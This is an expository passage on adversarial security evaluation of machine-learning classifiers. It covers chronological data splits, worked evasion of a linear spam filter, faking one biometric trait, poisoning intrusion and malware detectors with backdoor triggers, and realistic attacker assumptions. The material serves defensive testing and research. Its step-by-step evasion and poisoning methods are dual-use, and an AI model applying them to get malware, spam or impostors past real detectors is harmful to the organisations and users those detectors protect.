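The framework works with any standard method of dividing the data, including cross-validation, but Biggio and colleagues used a single chronological split in two of their three worked cases. They trained spam filters on the first 10,000 emails of a 2007 collection and tested them on the next 10,000. They trained an intrusion detector on one day's traffic and tested it on the next day's.

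Cross-validation on the same emails would train the filter partly on messages that arrived after the ones in the test set. The filter could then learn a new spam campaign from its later messages and be scored on catching the earlier ones, which no deployed filter can do. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi et al., 2018) calls this temporal bias and argues that it inflated published results for Android malware detectors, some with reported F1 scores as high as 0.99.

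The size of the effect varies a lot. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) classified Android malware by type with an average accuracy of 74.9% on a random split and 56.4% on a chronological one. *SEROA* (2026) tested three classifiers that identify the service behind encrypted network traffic, and their macro-F1 fell from over 90% to about 75%. On another traffic dataset, *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025) found that a random split raised accuracy by at least 3.5%.

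None of those comparisons included an attacker. Zaro repeated part of the attack on intrusion detectors, using the earliest 70% of each traffic class for training and the latest 30% for testing. Each cell gives the random-split result first and the chronological-split result second. The last column covers changes that at most roughly double the value of a typical feature.

| Detector | Unaltered attacks detected | False positives | Altered attacks detected |
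|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% / 99.5% | 1.0% / 1.6% | 99.8% / 98.5% |
| XGBoost | 100% / 99.8% | 1.0% / 1.4% | 99.8% / 98.2% |
| 1D-CNN | 99.9% / 96.2% | 1.0% / 1.6% | 90.9% / 80.3% |

With the chronological split, the neural network missed about twice as many altered attacks as with the random split, and XGBoost missed about nine times as many, though still very few. False positives also rose, because Zaro had set the thresholds on earlier benign traffic. The random split had therefore understated both missed attacks and false positives. Splitting all the data at a single date could have been an even harder test, since Zaro split each class separately and every type of attack in the test set also appeared in training.

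A single chronological split can also mislead, because the results may depend on where the evaluator cuts the data. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck". Repeating the test with several cut-off dates shows how much the results vary with the choice of date.

The evaluator also has to know what event each date records. Android apps carry a creation date in their code, but attackers can easily change it, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Sorting apps by that date gives the attacker some control over whether a sample goes into the training or test set. Chow and colleagues recommend using the date the app appeared in a market. Dates from VirusTotal were a poor substitute because, for malware from 2023, they matched the Google Play upload dates no better than random later dates did. Of the Android malware data sets the researchers surveyed, 95% broke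 at least three of their recommendations on dates and other aspects of data collection.

Some data sets have no usable dates. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot cannot show drift, however the evaluator splits it. Near-identical samples are a separate problem, because a classifier can recognise a test sample that closely matches one from training. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes a "disjoint" split that keeps such samples on the same side of the split. Zaro deleted exact copies and flows that appeared under conflicting labels, which together made up 384,774 of about 2.1 million flows.

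### Three complete specifications

The 2014 paper applies the framework to a spam filter, a system that identifies people by face and fingerprint, and a network intrusion detector. In each case the attacker wants the classifier to accept malicious samples.

| | Spam filter | Face and fingerprint system | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data the attacker changes | Test | Test | Training |
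| Class priors | Unchanged | Unchanged | Malicious share of training data raised to $p_{\max}$, from 0 to 50% |
| Samples under control | All spam, no legitimate email | All impostors, no genuine users | All malicious training packets, no legitimate ones |
| Features | Any word, up to $n_{\max}$ per email | One of two matching scores | All 256 byte frequencies |
| $p_{\rm tr}(A{=}\mathrm{T}\mid\mathrm{M})$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
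| $p_{\rm ts}(A{=}\mathrm{T}\mid\mathrm{M})$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| What the attacker knows | The features and every weight | The target's identity and the traits in use | The features and the type of classifier |

The attacker controls either all or none of each class in these cases, so step 2 of the sampling procedure leaves nothing to chance.

### Spam filtering

The filters in this test add up word weights. Let $x_i$ be 1 if word $i$ occurs in the email and 0 if it does not. The filter calculates

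$$g(\mathbf{x})=w_0+\sum_i w_i x_i$$

and accepts the email as legitimate if $g(\mathbf{x})<0$. The spammer looks for the altered email $\mathbf{x}'$ with the lowest score, subject to the limit on changed words:

$$\min_{\mathbf{x}'}\; g(\mathbf{x}')\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i|x'_i-x_i|\le n_{\max}$$

The spammer can lower the score by $|w_i|$ either by disguising a word that is present and has a positive weight, or by inserting a word that is absent and has a negative weight. Each change has the same effect whatever the spammer does to the other words, so the best attack consists of the $n_{\max}$ such changes with the largest $|w_i|$.

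Suppose that $w_0=-0.5$ and the vocabulary has six words:

| Word | Weight | In the email? | Best move | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | +2.0 | Yes | Misspell it | 2.0 |
| meeting | −1.5 | No | Insert it | 1.5 |
| watch | +1.2 | Yes | Misspell it | 1.2 |
| regards | −0.8 | No | Insert it | 0.8 |
| prize | +0.9 | No | Leave it out | 0 |
| invoice | −0.4 | Yes | Keep it | 0 |

The original email scores $-0.5+2.0+1.2-0.4=2.3$, so the filter flags it. One change lowers the score to 0.3, and the filter still flags the email. A second lowers it to −1.2, and the email gets through. A spammer allowed three changes would make a third, lowering the score to −2.4, because the extra margin lets the email through even if the organisation later makes the filter stricter.

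Biggio and colleagues built the test set by applying this attack to every spam email in the test data and leaving the legitimate emails unchanged. They edited the feature vectors directly, because an email can contain any combination of words. They repeated the test for increasing values of $n_{\max}$.

The eight filters performed almost equally without an attack, but their performance differed under attack. Each filter was scored by the area under its ROC curve up to 10% false positives, and every score reached zero somewhere between 30 and 50 changed words. A score of zero means that the filter catches no spam at any threshold that flags up to 10% of legitimate mail.

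The derivation suggests a reason for the separation, though the experiment did not check it. After $n$ changes, the score of an email has fallen by the sum of the $n$ largest helpful weights. A filter that relies on a few heavily weighted words therefore loses its evidence in fewer changes than one that spreads the same evidence over many words, and a test on unaltered mail may not show this difference. The experiment also used only one split, so it does not show how much the order of the closer filters would vary with other mail.

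### Biometric authentication

The second system compares a person's face and fingerprint with the stored records of the user they claim to be. Each comparison produces a matching score, and these two scores are the features. Genuine users form the legitimate class and impostors the malicious class. The system treats the scores as independent within each class, multiplies their likelihood ratios, and accepts the person if the product reaches a threshold $t$:

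$$\frac{p(x_{\rm face}|\mathrm{L})}{p(x_{\rm face}|\mathrm{M})}\cdot\frac{p(x_{\rm fing}|\mathrm{L})}{p(x_{\rm fing}|\mathrm{M})}\ge t$$

Biggio and colleagues tested whether an impostor must fake both traits to fool a system that checks face and fingerprint, as many designers believed. They assumed that every impostor could fake one trait perfectly. To simulate this, they replaced each impostor's face score with that of a genuine user, chosen at random from the test data, and left the fingerprint score unchanged. They then repeated the test with the traits reversed. The scores came from a public collection covering 517 people, with one genuine score per person for each trait and 266,772 impostor scores. They used a random 80% for training and the rest for testing.

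At the threshold that accepted 90% of genuine users, the system accepted 0.1% of impostors who faked nothing, 10% of those who faked the face, and about 70% of those who faked the fingerprint. The acceptance rate for genuine users did not change because the attack did not affect their scores.

Because the rule multiplies the ratios, faking one trait can be enough. Suppose $t=100$, a genuine fingerprint typically has a ratio of 10,000, and an impostor's own face has a ratio of 1/20. An impostor with a perfect fake fingerprint then gets a product of 500, so the system accepts them despite the wrong face. If a genuine face has a ratio of 200 and an impostor's own fingerprint has a ratio of 1/50, faking the face gives a product of 4, and the system rejects them. The most useful trait to fake is therefore the one that gives the strongest evidence of identity.

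The 70% figure is based on the assumptions that every impostor has a fake fingerprint and that the fake is perfect, and Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that these may be too pessimistic. The evaluator can relax the first assumption without another experiment. If 5% of impostors fake a fingerprint and the others fake nothing, the system accepts $0.05\times0.70+0.95\times0.001$, or 3.6%, of all impostors.

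The data model also covers several kinds of manipulation at once. The evaluator gives each sample one marker for a faked face and another for a faked fingerprint, and specifies how often the two occur together. This matters if an impostor who can fake one trait is more likely to be able to fake the other.

### Intrusion detection

The third case is the packet detector that Biggio and colleagues poisoned to compare two values of the setting $\gamma$. The detector collects its training traffic during operation, so an attacker can add packets to that traffic. Without an attack, the detector performed slightly better with $\gamma = 0.5$ than with $\gamma = 0.01$. At a contamination rate of about 1%, it performed worse with 0.5. With 0.01, its performance stayed steady until the rate reached about 30% and then declined only slightly.

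They kept the 20,000 legitimate training packets and added attack packets until these made up half of the training data. They stopped there because they thought it unrealistic for an attacker to control the majority. For a given $p_{\max}$, the training set contains $20{,}000/(1-p_{\max})$ packets:

| $p_{\max}$ | Training packets | Attack packets | Distinct attack packets, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
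| 1% | 20,202 | 202 | 129 |
| 5% | 21,053 | 1,053 | 204 |
| 50% | 40,000 | 20,000 | 205 |

The last column follows from the sampling procedure, which created each attack packet by copying the features of one of the 205 malicious test packets. By 5%, almost all of these were already represented in the training data, so raising $p_{\max}$ further mostly added more copies. At 50%, the training set contained each of them about 98 times. At high contamination rates, the experiment therefore shows how the detector responds to repetition, and an attacker with thousands of different intrusions might get a different result.

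The researchers recommended $\gamma=0.01$ unless the designer considers it unrealistic for an attacker to supply more than 1% of the training data. An evaluator can decide this directly if they know how much traffic outsiders can contribute between two rounds of training.

### Reading a security evaluation curve

A security evaluation curve plots performance against attack strength, such as $n_{\max}$ for the spam filters or $p_{\max}$ for the intrusion detector. Its value at zero strength is the result of an ordinary test. The biometric case has no such curve because each trait was either faked perfectly or not faked, but a test with fakes of varying quality would produce one.

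For evasion, the evaluator can often draw the whole curve from one set of attacks. They find the smallest change that gets each malicious sample past the classifier, and then count how many samples need more than a given amount. Suppose that ten spam emails need the following numbers of changed words to get past two filters:

- Filter A: 2, 4, 5, 5, 7, 9, 12, 15, 20 and 31
- Filter B: 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9

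| Words the spammer can change | Spam caught by A | Spam caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 60% | 100% |
| 7 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 0% |
| 20 | 10% | 0% |
| 31 | 0% | 0% |

An evaluator would choose B after testing only at five words, but A after testing only at ten. Summary figures can also mislead. The median number of words is similar for both filters, at 8 for A and 7.5 for B, which hides the difference between them. The area under each curve equals the mean number of words, 11 for A and 7.4 for B, so it favours A even for an organisation whose spammers never change more than five words. The choice depends on the range of attack strengths the evaluator considers realistic.

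Rankings of real classifiers change in the same way. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 defended classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, at different limits on the size of the change. With one common measure of size, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places across the range of limits, though some of these moves may reflect tiny differences in score. The rankings also depended on the measure of size. One classifier came first when the limit applied to the largest change in any pixel, but fell into the bottom half under the three other measures.

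The far end of the curve can be used to check the attack. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019) explains that every defence against evasion must eventually fail, because an attacker with no limit can replace the sample with one from the other class. If the classifier's performance never reaches zero, the attack is probably missing samples that evade it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends extending the horizontal axis until the attack always succeeds.

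That advice needs care when the attacker can't change some features. Such an intruder can't turn an attack flow into an arbitrary benign one, whereas a spammer can turn one email into any other. Zaro's exact search proved that nearly all the tested flows could not evade the tree-based detectors within the permitted changes, so a flat curve can be correct. To tell a secure classifier from a weak attack, the evaluator can temporarily remove the feature constraints and raise the limit. If the attack still fails, the search is faulty.

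The curve is a guarantee only if the attack is the worst possible at each strength. *Wild Patterns* (2017) describes this guarantee as an assurance that performance should drop by no more than a certain amount if the changes stay below a certain size. The spam attack is the worst possible on its test data, because the derivation proves that no other choice of words lowers the score further. For most other classifiers, a better attack could lower the curve.

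Scionis and colleagues use this one-sidedness to save computation. Suppose an organisation has measured its current classifier's curve with a thorough attack. If a quick attack puts a new candidate's curve below that one at every attack strength, the organisation can reject the candidate immediately, because a longer attack could only lower the candidate's curve further. If the candidate's curve is higher, the quick test is inconclusive.

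Poisoning curves take more computation, because the evaluator generally has to retrain the classifier for every point. The intrusion case shows why some of those points should be below 10%. One setting had already lost its advantage at 1%, so testing only at 0, 10%, 20% and so on would have missed the range where the better setting changed.

### Tools and practice in 2025 and 2026

Early evaluators wrote their own attack programs. *AdversariaLib* (2016) describes itself as the first open-source library for evaluating the security of learning algorithms, and it offered a single evasion attack. *secml* (2019) presents a broader library that its developers worked on for more than five years before releasing it. SecML-Torch is a newer library for testing deep learning models.

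Many such tools are no longer maintained. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, examined 28 of them and counted a tool as active if its main code had changed in the previous 180 days. On 21 January 2026, only five were active: the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), SecML-Malware, ASTRA-RL, SecML-Torch and LLMart. CleverHans, which had the most followers on GitHub, was inactive. An inactive tool may still work, but it may lack recent attacks, and testing with outdated attacks tends to make a classifier look more secure than it is.

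Two of the active tools, ART and SecML-Malware, are particularly relevant to security classifiers. Owotogbe and colleagues counted 74 attacks and 37 defences in ART. According to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), ART handles decision trees, random forests, support vector machines and logistic regression as well as neural networks. SecML-Malware attacks Windows malware classifiers, and *secml-malware* (2021) reports that only some of the tool's attacks need the classifier's gradients.

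Evasion accounted for 89.1% of the attacks that the 28 tools supported, so an evaluator repeating the spam test will find far more ready-made attacks than one repeating the intrusion test. The attacks supply only the altered samples, which correspond to the third factor of the data model. The evaluator still has to set the class priors and the attacker's share of each class, and to split the data by date. TESSERACT, also available as software, helps with the dates and the class ratio. Its extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), lets the evaluator choose the length of the test periods, and reports that even regularly retrained classifiers may perform inconsistently over time.

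Newer tools also test the attacks themselves. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which compares implementations of evasion attacks to find those that come closest to the worst case. Scionis and colleagues build on it by combining attacks that succeed on different samples. Their attacks all rely on gradients, so they can't properly test decision trees, which many malware and intrusion detectors use. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a framework with more than 50 attacks and a check for gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attack without making the classifier secure.

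Zaro's 2026 evaluation shows how much of the 2014 procedure survives. The class proportions of the test set were fixed in advance, every malicious test flow was an attack sample, a list of 42 features limited the changes, and the attack ran at four strengths. The main differences from the spam test are in how Zaro checked the result:

| | Spam test, 2014 | Main traffic test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data splits | One, chronological | Five, random, with a chronological comparison |
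| Attacks | One, optimal for linear filters | Five, plus random noise and an exact search for tree-based detectors |
| Performance measure | Area under the ROC curve up to 10% false positives | Detection rate at a target of 1% false positives |

Zaro prefers a fixed false positive rate because an average over all thresholds includes many that no operator would use. That average can be high even when detection is poor at a false positive rate that operators would accept. The 10% cap in the spam test only partly solves this problem, since few organisations would accept a filter that blocks one legitimate email in ten.

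The older test was stricter by default only in its chronological split. A current evaluation could easily combine the two approaches by running several attacks on several chronological splits. Owotogbe and colleagues add that the evaluator should record the exact version of the attack tool and of the software it depends on, so that the results can be compared later.

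## How strong should the assumed attacker be?

Biggio and colleagues assumed in their spam test that the spammer knew every word weight in the filter, and in their biometric test that impostors had perfect fakes. Few real attackers are that capable. Some researchers recommend assuming such attackers anyway, because a classifier that withstands them should also withstand weaker ones. Others argue that evaluators should start from what attackers really do.

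### The case for overestimating the attacker

Barreno and colleagues prefer to err on the side of overestimating the attacker's capabilities, which they describe as common practice in computer security. *Wild Patterns* adds that attacks with perfect knowledge of a classifier give empirical upper bounds on how far its performance can fall.

The argument behind this advice concerns the set $S$ of manipulations that an attacker can choose from. Suppose everything in a weak attacker's set is also in a strong attacker's set. Then, for the same classifier $f$ and the same measure of gain $G$:

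$$\max_{a\in S_{\rm weak}} G(a;\mathbf{x},f)\;\le\;\max_{a\in S_{\rm strong}} G(a;\mathbf{x},f)$$

A stronger attacker can always copy a weaker attacker's best attack, so the stronger attacker's best attack does at least as much damage. An attacker who knows more can also do at least as much damage as one who knows less, because they can ignore the extra information. For poisoning, this comparison requires both attackers to face the same learning procedure, because the attack changes the classifier.

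Suppose an organisation will accept a filter that lets through at most 10% of spam. It tests a filter against a spammer who can change 20 words per email, and wants to know what the result implies for a spammer who can change only 5.

| Result of the 20-word test | What follows for the 5-word spammer |
|---|---|
| The best possible attack gets 8% of spam through | At most 8% gets through |
| The best possible attack gets 60% through | Anything from 0% to 60% could get through |
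| A poor attack gets 8% through | Nothing, because a better 5-word attack might get 30% through |

A classifier that passes the strong test will therefore also pass the weak one, but only if the simulated attack was close to the best possible. If it fails the strong test, it may or may not pass the weak one.

The exact method of Sosnin and colleagues meets this condition, even for a poisoner who knows the model's parameters at every step of training. For most classifiers, the evaluator has to rely on the best attack found so far, and published comparisons may not identify it. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that researchers test new attacks under different set-ups and with different numbers of calls to the model, which can unfairly favour some attacks.

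The argument also fails if neither set contains the other. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, research on attacks that lower a classifier's overall accuracy has used two kinds of attacker. One changes a small fraction of the training samples a lot, and the other changes all of them slightly. Neither attacker can make all the changes the other can, so a classifier that withstands one may fail against the other.

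Even where the argument holds, an evaluator can assume too strong an attacker. Barreno and colleagues observe that if the attacker has arbitrary control of all the training data, it is hard to see how a classifier could learn anything useful. Every classifier would fail a test against such an attacker, so the test wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Preparing for an unrealistic attacker can also do harm, as in the example where an operator who guarded against every possible attack rate made the wrong decision 40% of the time.

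### Real and simulated biometric fakes

Earlier work had assumed the worst case, in which an impostor's fake is a perfect copy of the real trait. In 2012, Biggio and other researchers tested this assumption on face and fingerprint data that included fakes someone had actually made. They confirmed that an impostor can fool a two-trait system by faking only one trait. But they also found that assuming perfect copies can be too pessimistic and lead designers to be overly cautious.

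In the worked example from the biometric test, an impostor with a perfect fake fingerprint scored 500 and got past a threshold of 100. If the fakes people can make in practice are poorer, with a likelihood ratio only a tenth as high, the score falls to 50 and the system rejects the impostor. A designer who knew only the first result might raise the threshold above 500 to stop a fake that nobody can make, and so lock out genuine users.

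### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Many simulated attacks use gradients, which show how a small change to each feature would affect the classifier's output. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use methods that take less effort. Their main evidence is the set of 100 manipulated phishing pages that the NIST taxonomy also cites. The phishers had altered the style of the company's name on 25 of these pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20, and left out the company's name on 16. The researchers concluded that the phishers probably had not used gradients to make these changes, but acknowledged that they could not be certain.

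The conclusion is weaker than it looks because the sample included only pages the detector was uncertain about. A successful gradient attack would probably make the detector confident that a page was harmless, so the researchers would never have seen that page.

They also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. These numbers suggest that such attacks were rare in 2022, although victims can only report attacks they notice. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and listed several reasons to discount them, for example that academics carried out the attack without malice or that it would not have achieved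 a real attacker's goal.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors impractical, because outsiders can't see a deployed detector's gradients and the system isn't designed to accept their trial inputs. It favours the view that the most practical attacks are simple changes made blindly.

An evaluator may still have good reason to use gradients, because they are a fast way to find damaging changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the most damaging ones. The containment argument depends on which changes the attacker can make, and the method of finding them is part of the strategy.

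However, an attacker who gets no feedback may never find the best change. Even for attackers who do get feedback, published success rates can overstate how well attacks work in practice. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that studies of image classifiers reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 trial inputs, but it found such attacks less effective against commercial cloud services.

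A more serious problem with many worst-case tests is that a classifier can pass them and still fail against a phisher. A typical gradient attack on an image classifier may change every pixel, but only by an amount too small to notice, whereas the phishers deleted whole logos from their pages. An evaluator who assumes perfect knowledge and tiny changes therefore gives the attacker more knowledge than a phisher has, but less freedom to alter the page.

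### Cost, and the rest of the system

Apruzzese and colleagues want evaluators to estimate what an attack costs, because attackers compare costs with benefits. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without obvious common traces, not computing an adversarial example. That judgement dates from 2022 and could change if such tools become cheaper to build.

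The number of trial inputs is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 trial inputs. The winning pair used the fewest but submitted their last attempt on day 42, while one person working alone finished in 12 days with 608. The difference in days exaggerates the difference in effort, because the winners waited to see how others did. The team with 9,982 had probably automated its attempts, which may have taken little human work. A limit of 500 trial inputs would therefore exclude two of the four successful attacks, but not necessarily the ones that took the most effort.

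A real attacker also has to get past the rest of the system. At Facebook, a spammer has to avoid the checks for automated behaviour, then obtain an account that looks legitimate, and then behave enough like an ordinary user before a classifier examines the content. Spammers usually can't tell which layer blocked them. If every layer can block a post, the share of spam that gets past all of them is at most the share that gets past the content classifier, so testing that classifier alone can overestimate the danger.

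An attacker can also target other parts of the system instead of the classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack on the step that resizes images before classification. The resized image shows something different from the original, so the system gives the wrong answer for the original even though the classifier labels the resized image correctly. The specification should therefore state which components the attacker can reach.

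### How published studies describe the attacker

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used image data, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only 20% experimented on real machine-learning systems.

The researchers also had trouble working out what the attackers in the papers they read could do. One paper gave the attacker "direct access" to the model without explaining whether the attacker could read it or change it. Another said in a single sentence that the attacker had no access to the model but had access through its programming interface. The term "white-box" included knowledge of the training data in one paper and excluded it in another. The researchers recommend avoiding such labels and stating for every component whether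 the attacker can read it, change it or only send it inputs.

It is still unclear how often recent papers leave the attacker's capabilities unstated, but newer reviews have found gaps and generous assumptions. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that most studies left out some feature constraints. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) used a common description of the attacker to record 34 traits for each of 65 papers. A similar procedure could measure how often papers leave capabilities unstated.

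*Wild Patterns Reloaded* objects to two assumptions in poisoning research. Some attacks require control of almost the whole training set, so their success is unsurprising. Others assume that the attacker knows exactly which test sample the classifier will receive, so researchers design and test the attack on the same image. In practice, the lighting or camera angle might differ. The survey still considers such tests useful as worst cases, but asks for additional tests with assumptions less favourable to the attacker.

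*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) objects more broadly that most of the work it reviewed assumes attackers can insert or modify training data, whereas developers of language models usually restrict access to their data and filter it. The criticism is fair for private, curated data, but it doesn't apply everywhere because, as found earlier, attackers can feasibly modify public web pages.

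Real attackers can also be stronger than a cautious specification allows. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) report in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that extremists poisoned Google's image search by submitting pictures of portable ovens with a false, antisemitic label. An evaluator who ruled out control over labels as unrealistic would have missed this attack.

### Testing attackers with partial control

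Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, proposed a systematic way to weaken the assumed attacker. Their FAIL model describes an attacker by which features they know, what they know about the algorithm, which training instances they have, and which features they can change. The last, called leverage, corresponds to the fourth capability question, and the other three concern knowledge. The model treats the number of poisoned samples separately, as a budget.

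They used the model to check published work for hidden assumptions, asking whether each paper stated a limit on each item and tested the attack under that limit. For instance, the paper describing one well-known evasion attack specified what the attacker knew about the algorithm but not about the features.

The researchers then attacked the Android malware detector DREBIN to make it accept one particular malicious app. The attacker took benign apps that resembled the malicious one, added about ten of the malicious app's features to each, and got the altered apps into the training set with their correct, benign labels. The attacker could add up to 425 apps, or 0.5% of the training set, and tested the attack on a copy of the detector trained with whatever they knew. The table gives the results of 1,717 attacks.

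| Limit on the attacker | Success on the attacker's copy | Success on the real detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Knows 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| Knows 10% of the training data | 69% | 27% |
| Can change only features from the app's manifest | 32% | 32% |

An app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components, supplied about 40% of the features. Limiting the attacker to manifest features reduced success by about a third, but hiding features from the attacker reduced it far more. An evaluator who assumed full knowledge would have greatly overestimated the danger from an attacker who didn't know the features. The danger to the organisation stays lower only as long as the features stay secret.

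Suciu and colleagues also checked whether their attacker could get the labels the attack needed. They built 19,632 altered apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, the service that had supplied DREBIN's labels. For 11,847 of these, VirusTotal still considered the original app benign, and it judged 89% of those altered apps benign too. The assumption was mostly right, but about one in nine of the poisoned apps would have entered training without the benign label the attack needed.

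Leverage mattered in other applications too. One system used Twitter posts and public databases to predict which software flaws criminals would exploit. The attacker could post tweets but could not alter the databases, and only 6% of attacks succeeded. Another system predicted data breaches, partly from blacklists of suspicious computers. Attacks on it succeeded 5% of the time when the attacker could influence only a limited number of the features based on those lists, and 63% of the time when the attacker was less restricted.

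One result seems to contradict the containment argument. When the researchers poisoned an image classifier, the attack succeeded for 70% of targets when the attacker controlled every pixel and for 78% when the attacker could change only three quarters of them. But an attacker with full control could have left the other quarter unchanged. The researchers think the restriction made the poisoned images less conspicuous than those the unrestricted attack produced. With 100 targets per test, the gap could also be partly due to chance. Either way, the success rate measured for the attacker with full control was not an upper bound.

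### A recent specification in detail

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, combine realistic limits with some very generous assumptions. They attacked a system in which a neural network classifies files as malicious or benign and a drift detector picks out the files least like the training data. Staff examine the 500 most unusual files from a month's collection of 6,212 Windows files or 4,103 Android apps. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels a malicious file benign and the drift detector doesn't send it to the staff.

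| Part of the specification | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Training or test data | Test data for evasion, both for poisoning |
| Class priors | No target, but the added training samples are all benign and slightly lower the share of malware |
| Samples | Every malicious file in the test, and every sample added to the training set, with correct labels |
| Features | Increases only, in 17 of 2,381 Windows features or any of 16,978 Android features, up to a limit |
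| Knowledge | The features, and 10% of the original training files in each class |

The attacker calculates one set of changes that should work on any malicious file. For evasion, they apply them to malware at test time. For poisoning, they also apply them to benign files and get those files into the training set, so that the changes act as a backdoor trigger. The table shows how often altered malware fooled the classifier alone. Each range covers three networks that the attacker used to calculate the changes.

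| Permitted changes | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, up to a quarter of each feature's range | 78–79% | 74–86% |
| Windows, up to the full range | 96–100% | 91–100% |
| Android, up to 50 features | 71–72% | 87–88% |
| Android, up to 500 features | 95–99% | 99.6–100% |

The poisoning figures are for 1,000 added Windows files or 4,000 added Android apps. Access to the training data clearly helped the attacker when the changes to Android apps were small. It did not consistently help with Windows files, where evasion alone already worked well.

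Larger changes to malware did not always work better against the whole system. CADE, one of the drift detectors, compresses each file into a short list of numbers and measures the file's distance from the centre of each class. Beyond a certain size, larger changes made malware look so unusual that CADE sent more of it to the staff, and the overall success rate fell. Large changes could still work well against Transcendent, which uses the distance to a decision boundary, because a file far from the benign centre can also be far from the boundary.

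More poisoned samples could also reduce the attack's overall success. Yang and colleagues explain that the network behind CADE has to tell the poisoned files apart, runs out of room near the benign centre, and moves files with the trigger further away. Their measurements only partly support this. As the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from the centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 in one test with a small network, but fell from 0.63 to 0.59 in the corresponding test with a larger network.

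An attacker who may make large changes can also make small ones, and one who can add 1,000 files can also add 100. So if success falls as the limit rises, as it does here, the simulated attack is no longer the best available. That is plausible because the attacker calculated the changes to fool either a copy of the classifier or a copy of the drift detector's network, but never both. An evaluator can partly correct such results by reporting, at each limit, the highest success rate found at or below that limit. For example, if an attack succeeds 70% of the time with small changes and 55% with large ones, an attacker allowed large changes can achieve at least 70%.

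The four main assumptions differ in how well they hold up:

- **Correct labels.** This is reasonable, since the poisoned files really are benign. The VirusTotal test suggests that some would still be labelled malicious, so the assumption slightly favours the attacker.
- **Knowledge of 10% of the data.** The figure is a guess, and the DREBIN results show that it can matter a lot. Letting the attacker know all the features is probably more generous, so the evaluator should vary both.
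- **Preserved function.** The Windows limit rests on earlier work about which features an attacker can change without breaking a file. The Android limit is much looser, because it treats every feature as something the attacker can add separately, whereas Pierazzi and colleagues found that adding real code brings other features with it.
- **Only poison among the added samples.** Yang and colleagues chose this to isolate the effect of poisoning. In practice, the drift detector would also select genuine new files. The assumption looks like a worst case, but success sometimes fell as poison was added, so a mixture could turn out to be more dangerous.

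The assumed number of poisoned samples is also doubtful. The attacker makes them from the benign files they know, about 4,095 Android apps, so the largest test uses nearly all of them. At 500 files a month, the staff would need eight months to examine 4,000, unless the check they use for labelling is much quicker.

### Weakening the attacker step by step

An evaluator can use the containment argument to order the tests. The first test assumes the strongest attacker that the organisation can't rule out, and uses the best attack available. If the classifier passes and the attack was thorough, the evaluator can skip every attacker whose options were all available to the first one. If the classifier fails, the evaluator removes one capability at a time and repeats the test.

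Suppose a spammer who knows the word weights and can change 20 words gets 60% of spam past a filter. If the spammer can change only 5 words, the figure falls to 25%, and if they also don't know the weights, it falls to 8%. The filter therefore meets the 10% limit only while the weights stay secret. The evaluator would have missed this by testing only the last attacker, or by testing only the first and rejecting the filter.

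Naming the level of attacker makes such results easier to compare. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that search the web and write reports, ranks attackers from weakest to strongest. Most studies assume one near the bottom, who can publish web pages but doesn't know what users will ask and can't control search rankings. The strongest attacker controls the search service or other tools the system uses. A ranking like this supports the containment argument only if each attacker can do everything the weaker ones can.

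Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should test attackers with perfect knowledge, but they argue that a company with a limited budget has to deal with likely attacks first. They suggest estimating how likely an attack is from its cost and benefit to the attacker, combining that with the damage it would do, and comparing the resulting risk with the cost of a defence. They also warn against assuming an attacker who has very little knowledge or control but uses elaborate methods when a simpler one would achieve the same goal. Before paying for a defence against someone who steals the spam filter's word weights, the organisation should therefore check how much spam gets through when the spammer just puts the text in an image.
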